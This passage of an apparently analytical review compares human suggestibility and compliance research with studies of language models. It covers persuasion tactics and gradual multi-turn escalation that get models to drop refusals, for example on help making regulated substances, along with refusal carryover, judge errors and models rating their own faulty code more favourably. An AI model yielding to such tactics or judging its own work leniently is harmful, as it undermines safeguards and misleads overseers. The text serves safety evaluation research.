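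Memory errors in people and source errors in models should respond to different conditions. In people, closely related word pairs produce more false memories because the second word comes to mind easily. In the first experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, closely related pairs made the models slightly more accurate at copying the word they were given. For a model, the number of turns, the style of the text and the formatting of the transcript may matter more than the time between a suggestion and a question.

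Speaker tags also can't settle every question about sources. In Madiraju's example, the passage about the Normans and the invented number of settlements both came from the user. The tags show who sent the message, but not which parts come from the passage and which are the user's own assumptions. To answer correctly, the model has to work that out from the wording and layout, much as a person would.

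### Commitment or ordinary use of context?

A model's earlier answer could influence its next one simply because it is part of the text, in which case it would have the same influence whoever gave it. It could also have extra influence because the model itself gave it, which would be closer to a person's commitment to an earlier answer. The evidence conflicts on whether this extra influence exists.

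Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to judge the safety or correctness of actions such as changes to a program. The models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in a user's message, which made them worse judges. When program changes appeared in a user's message, a randomly chosen working change would be rated above a faulty one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the changes were in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated them in the same reply. Ratings of faulty changes rose the most.

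Telling the model outright that it had written a text had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually written the text, and much weaker or absent when a person or another model had. So the text's position in the transcript was not enough to produce the full bias. But putting the text in the user's message also put it in a new context, so some of the difference may come from the rest of the conversation rather than the change of speaker.

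Wang and Koch also found that models gave a moral position more weight when the prompt described it as their own, though this effect was much weaker in newer models. By contrast, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference in internal activity when a whole conversation was presented as one user message, but it examined only five conversations and two versions of one small model.

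These findings may not contradict each other. Almost half of the models that Li and colleagues tested had no distinct mark for their own messages, and a small model from 2024 may not have had one either. Also, putting a conversation into a single message removes the tags but keeps the style. If the replies sound like the model, the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that its internal activity may still represent them as its own. Then the two versions would look alike even if authorship mattered.

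Changing the format can also have effects unrelated to authorship. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), models wrote longer, more cautious answers when the same question-and-answer history was split into separate turns than when it was one long prompt. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that altering a model's earlier replies changed how well it did later, even when the history stayed the same length, though only some replies had this effect. Either explanation could account for this, since the alterations changed the content of the context. Armstrong's experiment on self-commitment can't separate the two explanations either, because it never attributed the first answer to another speaker.

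### An experiment that could separate them

Adding a second speaker to that design would address the problem. The model would read a question, a one-word answer and a second question, as before, but the answer would sometimes come from the model and sometimes from someone else. For each speaker s, the coupling would be

κ(s) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes, s) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No, s),

and the extra effect of the model's own answer would be

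κ(model) − κ(other).

If the coupling were 1.5 for the model's own answer and 1.1 for the other speaker's, most of the effect would be ordinary use of context, and at most 0.4 could be the model's commitment to its own answer. One-word answers suit this comparison because they have almost no style to reveal who wrote them.

A different AI would be a better choice for the other speaker than a user, because models tend to agree with users for other reasons. The other AI's answer would appear in a quoted record, so one version should present the model's own answer that way too. Otherwise, the effect of authorship couldn't be separated from the effect of quoting. The model should also answer as an assistant, because a survey respondent would have a good reason to use its own first answer but not another speaker's.

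Even then, a model might have a good reason to trust itself more than another AI. To remove that reason, the experimenter could tell the model that a coin toss had determined the first answer. The answer would then provide no evidence, whoever appeared to give it. If it still influenced the model more when it appeared in the model's own turn than when it was attributed to another AI, commitment would explain the difference much better than a sensible use of evidence.

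Editing the authorship mark would be a stricter test because the words and tags could stay the same. If commitment depends on the mark, replacing the mark's values on the model's own answer with those from another speaker's answer should reduce the coupling, while equally large edits in random directions should not. Models without the mark should show little difference between speakers even without edits.

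A last version would use answers the model really gave, since Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias with these. The reasons that led a model to answer Yes will often lead it to a consistent answer to the next question, and this consistency is not commitment to the first answer. The experimenter would therefore have to keep each real answer and its context unchanged, move only the answer from the model's turn to another speaker's, and see whether the second answer changes.

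## Which conversational patterns erode refusals?

Unlike a witness who accepts a false detail, a model can drop a refusal and give help that its developers trained it to withhold without getting any facts wrong. Research on compliance, which studies why people agree to requests, is therefore more relevant here than research on memory. The best-known finding in compliance research is that people agree to a large request more often if they have already agreed to a small one.

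### Small requests before large ones

In 1966 Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in California and asked each to let a team of men spend two hours in her home listing her household products. The request succeeded with 22% of the women who had received no earlier call and 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. Psychologists call this increase the foot-in-the-door effect. In another group, who had received an earlier call that described the soap survey without asking the questions, 28% agreed. The earlier contact alone therefore explained little of the increase, although the rates are imprecise because each group had only 36 women.

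*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that no other study has found an effect as large as the original. In its direct replication in Poland and Ukraine, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis that pooled many studies, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between first receiving a small request and agreeing to a later, large one was 0.17. If half of all participants agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58.5% agree after a small request, compared with 41.5% without one. The technique worked only when the request was prosocial, such as an appeal for a charity. The time between the two requests made no difference.

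*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results from studies in which people first did, recalled or imagined something good. For prosocial foot-in-the-door studies, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.21). A separate analysis of 132 results from studies that began with something bad found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. If anything, people compensated by behaving better afterwards.

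Based on the human research alone, we would therefore expect a small effect on models, and perhaps none when the final request is harmful. The comparison is inexact, because the milder request that precedes a harmful one may itself be harmless. The human effect also has more than one cause. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes that can influence whether people agree, including commitment, conformity, a wish to be consistent and a changed view of oneself.

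### Seven persuasion tactics

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested the foot-in-the-door technique and six other tactics on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation ended with a request for help making one of six regulated substances. They chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For each tactic, they wrote one version that used it and a control meant to be similar in length, tone and context.

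The experiment included 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, tactic and version, for a total of 126,000. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Average compliance was 35.3% in the controls and 51.3% with a tactic. Every tactic raised average compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

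| Tactic | Compliance in the control (%) | Compliance with the tactic (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the model first answers a milder request | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Unity: the person asking is a relative | 23 | 45 | 22 |
| Social proof: other people commonly ask | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Authority: the person asking is a famous expert | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Scarcity: little time remains | 54 | 63 | 9 |
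| Liking: the user praises the model | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity: the user has done the model a favour | 24 | 31 | 7 |

The milder request increased compliance by far the most. Average compliance across the other six tactics rose from about 34% to 46%.

The seven control rates range from 19% to 57%, even though all are averages over the same models and substances. This 38-point spread is larger than any tactic's effect. The controls differed because each had to match the background story of its tactic. The commitment control was the bare request with no story, and the models complied with it 47% of the time.

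The messages that used authority, praise, a favour or a family tie succeeded less often than simply asking. This may be because an invented scene makes a model more cautious, or because the model plays a character who declines. The overall increase of 16 points therefore estimates what a tactic adds to a particular kind of message, and a user who switched from a plain request to one of these messages might well succeed less often. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the tactics, because the effects depended heavily on the wording.

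Individual cases can also differ widely from the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6% of requests for one substance when a stranger asked and 66% when a sister did. Across all models and substances, the same change raised compliance by only 22 percentage points.

### Commitment, example or topic?

The rise from 47% to 83% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, roughly twice the average foot-in-the-door effect in people, but it may not involve anything like commitment. The control was a single message. In the multi-turn version, the model had already discussed a related topic, and its context included a detailed reply to a similar request. Any of these differences could have raised compliance on its own.

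An earlier helpful reply could be enough on its own to weaken a later refusal. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them, apparently by continuing the pattern. A model that sees one helpful reply to a chemistry question may likewise produce another. The topic could also matter, because a conversation that begins with harmless chemistry makes the next question look more like coursework.

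One of Freedman and Fraser's groups heard about the survey without answering it, which suggests a better control. The user would raise the milder topic, and the model would reply without carrying out the milder request. In another control, the model would complete an equally long, harmless task on an unrelated topic. If the model still complied with the later request much less often in both controls than after the milder request, neither the topic nor the presence of an earlier turn could explain the whole effect.

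The reciprocity messages also serve as a rough control. In both the control and tactic versions, the user rather than the model supplied instructions for a milder, related substance before making the final request. The model complied 24% of the time with the control version and 31% with the tactic, compared with 47% for the bare request and 83% after it had answered the milder request itself.

This suggests that a related example in the context isn't enough to raise compliance, and that it matters whether the model gave the answer in its own turn. The evidence is weak because the messages also contained a story about a favour, and the text the user supplied may have differed from what the model would have written. A direct comparison would change only whether the same instructions appear in the model's turn or in the user's message.

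*Call Me A Jerk* (2025) describes an earlier pilot study by Meincke and colleagues with an older, smaller model, GPT-4o mini. In 28,000 conversations, the seven tactics raised compliance from 33% to 72%. When asked to insult the user, the model complied 19% of the time if the user asked directly and 100% of the time if the user had first obtained a milder insult. The direct request, which served as the control, also had no earlier turn.

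The pilot's test of scarcity included a control in which the user said there was unlimited time to help with a task, the model agreed to do its best, and the user then asked for the insult. Although the model had committed itself to helping, in the ordinary sense of the word, it complied only 13% of the time, slightly less often than when the user asked directly. At least for this model and this request, then, an earlier turn and a general promise can't explain the jump to 100%, which required an earlier reply of the same kind as the one the user wanted.

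The average increase in compliance fell from about 39 percentage points in the pilot to 16 in the later study. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' ability to reason and to the pilot's use of an easier request, the insult. The second explanation doesn't fit the pilot's results. According to the news report *These psychological tricks can get LLMs to respond to "forbidden" prompts*, compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drug requests, so the increase was about the same for both. The newer models may well be harder to persuade, but the substances and the wording of the messages also changed between the studies.

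### Does one refusal lead to another?

If an earlier answer makes a model more willing to help, an earlier refusal might make it less willing. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, call this persistence of a behaviour from one turn to the next carryover. They gave three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters a series of requests from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two public test sets of requests that a cautious model should decline. They began each conversation with an example refusal they had written, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases. A manual check of 900 replies, covering refusals and the study's other behaviours, found about 6.5% misclassified.

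On SORRY-Bench, the chance of a refusal was 90% after a refusal but only 33% after an answer. On Do-Not-Answer, the figures were similar, at 89% and 30%.

Simhi and colleagues describe these sequences with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If rₙ is the probability that the language model refuses request n, then

rₙ₊₁ = 0.90 rₙ + 0.33 (1 − rₙ) = 0.33 + 0.57 rₙ.

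After an answer, the chance of a refusal is 33% on the next request, 52% on the one after that and 63% on the third. After a refusal, the chance starts at 90% and falls. Both sequences approach about 77%, the solution to r = 0.33 + 0.57r, where r is the chance of a refusal. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of 0.57 with each request, from 57 points to 32 and then to 19.

Refusals also come in longer runs than answers, averaging 1/0.10 = 10 replies in this chain, compared with 1/0.33, or about 3, for answers. If these figures described cause and effect, getting a model to answer one request would make it much more likely to answer the next, but the advantage would mostly disappear within a few requests.

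### Why similar questions can imitate carryover

The order of the requests could explain the 57-point gap, even if the model's earlier replies had no effect. Simhi and colleagues arranged the requests so that each one resembled the one before it. Suppose a model ignores the conversation history, always refuses questions about weapons, and always answers questions about diets. If it gets all the weapons questions first and then all the diet questions, nearly every refusal will follow a refusal and nearly every answer will follow an answer, which would look like strong carryover from earlier replies.

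When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the requests, most of the gap disappeared. On SORRY-Bench, the models refused 75% of the time after a refusal and 66% after an answer, so the gap fell from 57 points to 9. On Do-Not-Answer, it fell from 59 points to about 4.

Simhi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, and that a change of topic breaks it. But shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, which alone could have produced the original gap, so the shuffled results fit either explanation.

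A better check compares replies to the same question. Simhi and colleagues built conversations from a smaller pool of 200 questions, so that questions repeated, and kept the questions that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Whether the model refused was related to its previous reply, with a gap of about 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 5 on Do-Not-Answer. Differences between the questions can't explain this gap, so the conversation history evidently had some effect.

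The effect is much smaller than 57 points, even though this check used only questions to which Llama had given both kinds of reply. Such questions made up about 10% of those that came up more than once in similarly ordered conversations in SORRY-Bench, and 16% in Do-Not-Answer. These percentages may be somewhat low, because a question that appeared only two or three times had few chances to get a different reply. Still, the history made no visible difference to Llama's decision on most repeated questions.

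Even a 17-point gap might not be caused by the previous reply, because something earlier in the conversation may have made the model refuse both questions. An experimenter could test this by writing either a refusal or an answer into the model's previous turn, as Armstrong did with Yes and No, and then asking the same question in both cases. If the effect were 17 points and passed only through the latest reply, it would shrink to about 3 points by the second request (0.17² ≈ 0.03). It might fade more slowly, since Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three places back also had some predictive value.

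Simhi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. For each behaviour, they averaged the activity in replies that showed it and in replies that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals, depending on the model and test set, and at most 14 degrees for factual errors. Behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more (a rank correlation of 0.78), which they call a "geometric trap".

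Shuffling the conversations barely changed the angles for refusals but removed most of the persistence, which makes the trap explanation less convincing. So a model's internal activity can distinguish refusing from answering very clearly without trapping the model in either. The angle may just be larger for behaviours that are easier to tell apart.

### Gradual escalation

In gradual escalation, a user works up to a request the model would refuse by first making milder, related ones. Each message asks for slightly more than the last and often refers to the model's previous reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied how this affects the internal activity of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with ordinary safety training and one with additional training called circuit breakers. This additional training changes the model's internal activity on harmful text so that the model can't continue writing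 it.

Circuit breakers work well against single-message attacks, which succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average across the various types tested earlier. When Bullwinkel and colleagues automated gradual escalation, 54.2% of attempts succeeded. The two figures come from different sets of requests, and the automated attacker could take up to ten turns and go back ten times to try again. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the language model judging success sometimes misapplied their definition, so for their detailed analysis they carried out five attacks by hand and verified that each had worked.

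They then trained a classifier on the models' internal activity during 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges. It was right on more than 99% of new single exchanges. They applied it to the final reply in each of the five conversations, first giving the model only the last exchange, then the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation.

As the history grew, the classifier tended to label less of the final reply as harmful, even though the reply's text never changed. The largest drop usually came when the input contained two exchanges instead of one. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the history with a blunt statement of what the attacker wanted, the classifier labelled much more of the reply as harmful.

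One explanation is that no single message looks harmful enough to trigger a refusal. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful reply, but its internal activity still resembles its activity during harmless exchanges. This would also explain why circuit breakers trained on single exchanges often fail in multi-turn conversations.

The final reply was identical in every version, so it was equally useful to someone planning harm whatever questions came before it. A model should take the conversation into account to some extent, since a question about a weapon means something different in a history lesson than in a threat. But a model that recognizes the reply as harmful on its own has little reason to treat it as harmless because of a few earlier messages.

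Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether the model's own replies were responsible. They hid the model's earlier replies while it processed the final one, but left the user's messages visible. In some conversations, the classifier then labelled more of the final reply as harmful, so the earlier replies had helped to make it look harmless. In others, hiding them made much less difference, and the user's messages seem to account for most of the effect.

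Self-commitment does not seem to be the main reason escalation works. If it were, hiding the model's replies should have mattered in every conversation, and presenting the whole conversation as one user message should not have made almost no difference, as it did. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, which used a milder request, the model's own answer may have been important. Both results could be right, because the experiments used different models, and one measured compliance while the other mainly measured internal activity.

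The analysis has other limits, some of which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier learned from single exchanges, so it may respond to the format or length of a conversation as well as to harm. A matched control would place the same final reply after an equally long, harmless conversation about something else. If the classifier labelled just as little of that reply as harmful, escalation wouldn't be the cause. All five conversations were also successful attacks, and without failed ones for comparison, it isn't clear that a more harmless-looking internal state makes an attack succeed.

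### Multi-turn refusals in current models

The companies that make the leading models now test refusals over whole conversations and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with changes in attackers' behavior. Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4.6 overall but raised concerns earlier about where a conversation was heading. A model needs this ability to resist gradual escalation, since each message may look acceptable on its own.

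Single messages and conversations need separate tests, as the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, over several turns. Testing only single messages would have suggested a general decline.

OpenAI says, based on its own tests and attempts by outside testers, that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even in longer interactions. Because each company compares its own models on tests it chooses, these results can show progress but not whether GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5.1 would resist the same user for longer.

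A product may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the conversation. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released in November use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If a safeguard blocks a reply that the model would have given, a tester who sees only the final result could mistake the block for a refusal by the model. Simhi and colleagues left refusals out of their tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 because of filters like these.

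### What witness research would have predicted

In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, praise raised models' compliance by only 7 points, tied for the smallest effect. The models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. This is a weaker effect than the experiments on suggestive interviews suggest. In the McMartin experiments, praise and criticism together roughly tripled children's false accusations about ordinary misdeeds.

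But the interviewers praised children for particular answers, so the children could learn which answers were welcome, whereas the user in Meincke and colleagues' experiment praised the model before it had replied. A proper test of the prediction would need a user who welcomes each partial answer, expresses disappointment at each refusal and then asks again, and a control user who makes the same requests but responds neutrally. If the children's behaviour is a guide, the model questioned by the first user should also comply more often with a later request that comes with no praise or criticism.

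Witnesses are easier to mislead when they trust the source, and authority had a modest effect on models too. A famous expert's name raised the models' compliance by 10 points in the 2026 study, compared with 40 points for the insult in the pilot. An expert's request may also be a legitimate reason for a model to help, whereas an interviewer's authority is not a legitimate reason for a witness to remember something.

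According to Gudjonsson's theory, a witness must also be uncertain before a suggestion can sway her. The closest equivalent in a model would be a request that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Meincke and colleagues asked only about substances that drew this mixed response, so their tactics may have had larger effects than they would on requests that models nearly always refuse. Including some of those requests would test whether the effects are smaller there.

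Witness research has no close equivalent of gradual escalation. The nearest is an interviewer who obtains a small false detail and then builds on it, but the danger there is that the witness will come to believe the detail, whereas in escalation every earlier reply can be true. The foot-in-the-door studies are a better source of predictions. Based on them, we would correctly expect a milder first request to make agreement to a later one more likely. We would not expect such a large effect on requests for harmful help, because in people the technique seems to work only when the request serves a good cause.

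The human findings and carryover lead to opposite predictions about repeated questioning. On the Gudjonsson scale, many people change their answers after criticism. If models did the same, a user who criticized a refusal and asked again would often succeed. If a refusal instead makes the next one more likely, asking again in the same conversation should usually fail, and the user would do better to start a new one. Simhi and colleagues' results don't show which prediction is right, because their simulated user made a different request each time and never objected to a refusal.

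## Are conversation length and repeated attempts enough to explain the effect?

A user who makes the same request ten times gets ten chances to succeed, even if nothing in the conversation makes the model more willing. The effect could also have other causes besides suggestion. A long conversation might weaken the effect of the model's instructions and training. The judge that evaluates the replies, usually another language model, might count too many of them as harmful. And a conversation can introduce relevant material that would change the answer without any suggestion.

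For factual answers, some experiments suggest that length and repetition explain little of the effect. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with and without one line of disagreement. The two versions had almost the same length and the same number of tries, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer far more often when the line was included. The evidence on refusals is weaker, because researchers have often compared a whole conversation with a single message.

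### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each try has the same chance p of success and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So if users repeat a request at each of ten turns and succeed in 40% of conversations, those conversations work no better than sets of ten separate chats with one request each. Comparing them with single chats would make them look eight times as effective.

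Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison in which one method of getting past refusals had 392 replies to choose from and the other had one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They liken the unequal comparison to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

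Bullwinkel and colleagues' results raise the same problem. Their automated attacker succeeded in 54.2% of conversations, compared with 3.8% for single-message attacks, but it had many more chances to succeed. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3.8% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 54% of the time. The close match is a coincidence, because many messages in an escalating conversation ask for something milder than the final request. Still, the gap between the two rates alone is not evidence that escalation works.

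Repetition can't explain Meincke and colleagues' result for the milder first request. The user made the final request only once in each version, and the researchers counted only the reply to that request.

The formula can also overstate what repetition achieves. Suppose the average chance of success over 100 requests is 5%. If every request has a 5% chance, about 40 of them will succeed at least once in ten tries. If 90 requests never succeed and the other ten succeed half the time, the average is still 5%, but only about ten will succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when enough problems have a success rate near zero, the average over all problems approaches 100% much more slowly than the rate for any single problem does. Researchers therefore have to run ten separate tries for each request, because they can't calculate the ten-try rate from an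 average.

### When later turns succeed more often

If every attempt has the same chance of success, repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one will succeed, but later attempts are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how safety varied by turn. Each of three open models talked to a second copy of itself, which played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests. The conversations continued after the model gave in, and a classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies.

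Independent attempts with a constant chance of success can't produce this decline, but conversation length need not be the cause. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of complying at each turn and always complies after the first time. Only 53% of its sixth replies would be safe (0.9⁶), even though a model that had refused until then would be no easier to persuade at the sixth turn than at the first. By the fifty-first reply, about 0.5% would be safe. Salmani and Lewis found much higher rates, so their models must sometimes have gone back to refusing, or been much harder to persuade in some conversations than in others. Even so, carryover of the kind Simhi and colleagues studied could account for much of the decline.

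The classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, so blunter requests probably don't explain the decline. However, a harmless-looking message can still refer back to the original request. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's earlier replies.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose that a share α of replies really are harmful. If a judge catches a share T of these and wrongly flags a share F of the rest, the rate it reports will on average be

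Tα + F(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each comply half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its other replies, but 90% and 30% of the second model's. A single model's measured rate could likewise differ between suggestive and neutral conversations if its replies differ in length or style.

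Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of refusals as successes will report at least one success in about 40% of ten-attempt sets, even if the model never complies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and reported success rates were often much too high. But people labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. These replies were probably harder to classify than ordinary ones, and they can't show how many harmful replies that judge missed.

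Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that search budgets and judges substantially change measured success rates.

The requests can also be a poor test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of "harmful" requests included a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A model that answers this question has not failed to refuse a harmful request.

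### Length and content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, make the strongest case that length matters by itself. They inserted irrelevant text between the information a model needed and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the material word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. When they inserted 30,000 tokens of blank space instead, GPT-4o's accuracy on exam questions hardly changed, but Claude 3.5 lost most of its accuracy. Gemini did better on arithmetic problems with the blank space than without it.

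*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that when a model only has to look up a fact, the content of the added text matters far more than its length. Liu hid a sentence giving "the secret code of the river" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, was right at least 96% of the time. When the filler was other sentences of the same form, it was right only 11–21% of the time in texts of 8,000 tokens or more.

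Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same river. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models Liu tested were right 97–100% of the time without such a sentence and 25–52% of the time with at least one. A text with two codes for the river gives no reason to prefer either, so this doesn't show that the models are easily misled. But a suggestive conversation also repeats a rival detail, which may compete with the correct one whether or not the questions are leading. A comparison conversation matched only for length wouldn't control for this.

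Liu also challenges part of Du and colleagues' evidence. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when they hid the filler from the model but kept its place in the sequence. In Liu's test, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it, so the hiding caused the drop. However, Liu found, as Du and colleagues had, that visible blank space lowered accuracy on exam questions. Length may therefore reduce accuracy more when a task requires reasoning.

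Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, varied the length and content of conversations separately. They asked three small open models 999 yes/no questions, either on their own or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural confirmations, talk about related topics, talk about invented terms, or similar talk about invented terms that also pushed towards the wrong answer. The models could also answer "I don't know".

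Phi-4-mini's ratio of correct to wrong answers rose as conversations got longer, whatever the earlier conversation was about. DeepSeek-7B's ratio also rose, except after misleading conversation, where length had no significant effect. These gains may partly come from adapting to the question format, since DeepSeek-7B answered only 14% of the questions correctly when each was asked on its own, far below chance.

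Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. After misleading talk, it became steadily less accurate as the conversation got longer, and it said "I don't know" less often. After talk about invented terms without the misleading push, its accuracy did not fall with length. For this model, the misleading content explains the decline better than the number of turns does. The experiment covered only factual questions, so it doesn't establish what happens to refusals.

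### Tasks revealed over several turns

Conversations can also lower accuracy when nobody says anything misleading. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split tasks such as arithmetic problems and programming exercises into pieces, and a simulated user revealed them one turn at a time. In one problem, the user asks how long a boy needs to prepare for a snowball fight and only later mentions that some of his snowballs melt. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from about 90% to 65%. When the user gave the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

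Length is an unlikely explanation, because the loss appeared in conversations of only two turns. Repeated attempts helped the models, since each conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct. Two models showed no comparable loss on a translation task, where they could translate each new piece without revising the rest.

The models seem to have answered too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers. In one version, the user restated all the information in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6% in these conversations, compared with 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message at the start, so the earlier turns lowered its score by about 14 points. A suggestive conversation that reveals its facts gradually would lower accuracy in the same way, so a neutral comparison has to reveal them at the same pace.

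### Debate and reading

A debate and a long text both add to the context, but only the debate includes someone trying to change the model's mind. Geng and colleagues tested four models with both. The debates lasted ten rounds and covered moral dilemmas and requests that some models accept and others refuse. For the reading test, the models read texts with a political leaning and answered questions about political issues before and after.

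| Stated beliefs changed (%) | After debate | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 |

GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political beliefs after researching the topics itself. But Grok 4, which did not take part in the debates, changed 27.2% of its stated beliefs after reading.

The texts ran to as many as 80,000 words, probably far more than a ten-round debate, so length is unlikely to explain why debate had the larger effect. In a related test, in which one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs also changed mostly in the early rounds. But the debates were about unfamiliar dilemmas and the reading was about politics, and GPT-5 may simply hold its political positions more firmly.

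A debate also supplies arguments, so some of the 54.7% may be reasonable changes of mind. But relevant information doesn't fully explain the effect of reading, because the shifts did not consistently shrink when Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question.

### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model may correctly direct a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later it may give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement includes no figures and does not separate the effect of length from that of content. Over a long conversation, a person in distress may repeat a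 request, explain it differently or reject earlier advice, and any of these could affect the reply.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations that the company chose because they were likely to cause failures. Such figures depend on what counts as a good reply, and clinicians who rated the models' responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In an accompanying addendum, OpenAI says it uses language models to grade replies in its safety tests.

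OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further progress in May 2026, with safe responses in long-conversation tests improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI trained the model to use earlier signs of risk when interpreting a later request that might look ordinary on its own, so a longer history can make a model safer. A test that counted every difference between a fresh chat and a long conversation as a fault would penalise a model for using earlier signs that a user was in danger.

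### A fair test

An adequate experiment would keep length, topic and the number of tries equal and vary only whether the user's questions are suggestive. To test factual answers, the user could spend ten turns asking about the carjacking account proposed earlier, which mentions no logo on the suspect's shirt. The suggestive questions would presuppose a logo, for example by asking what colour it was. The neutral questions would mention a logo just as often but only ask whether the account describes one. Neither set would include evidence or arguments, since those might give the model a good reason to change its answer. Both conversations would end with the same question, asked once.

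Adding two conditions, a fresh chat and an equally long conversation about something unrelated, would help identify the cause. The table shows the expected error rates on the final question under each explanation.

| Invented error rates (%) | Fresh chat | Unrelated talk | Neutral questions | Suggestive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length matters | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only topic or mention matters | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
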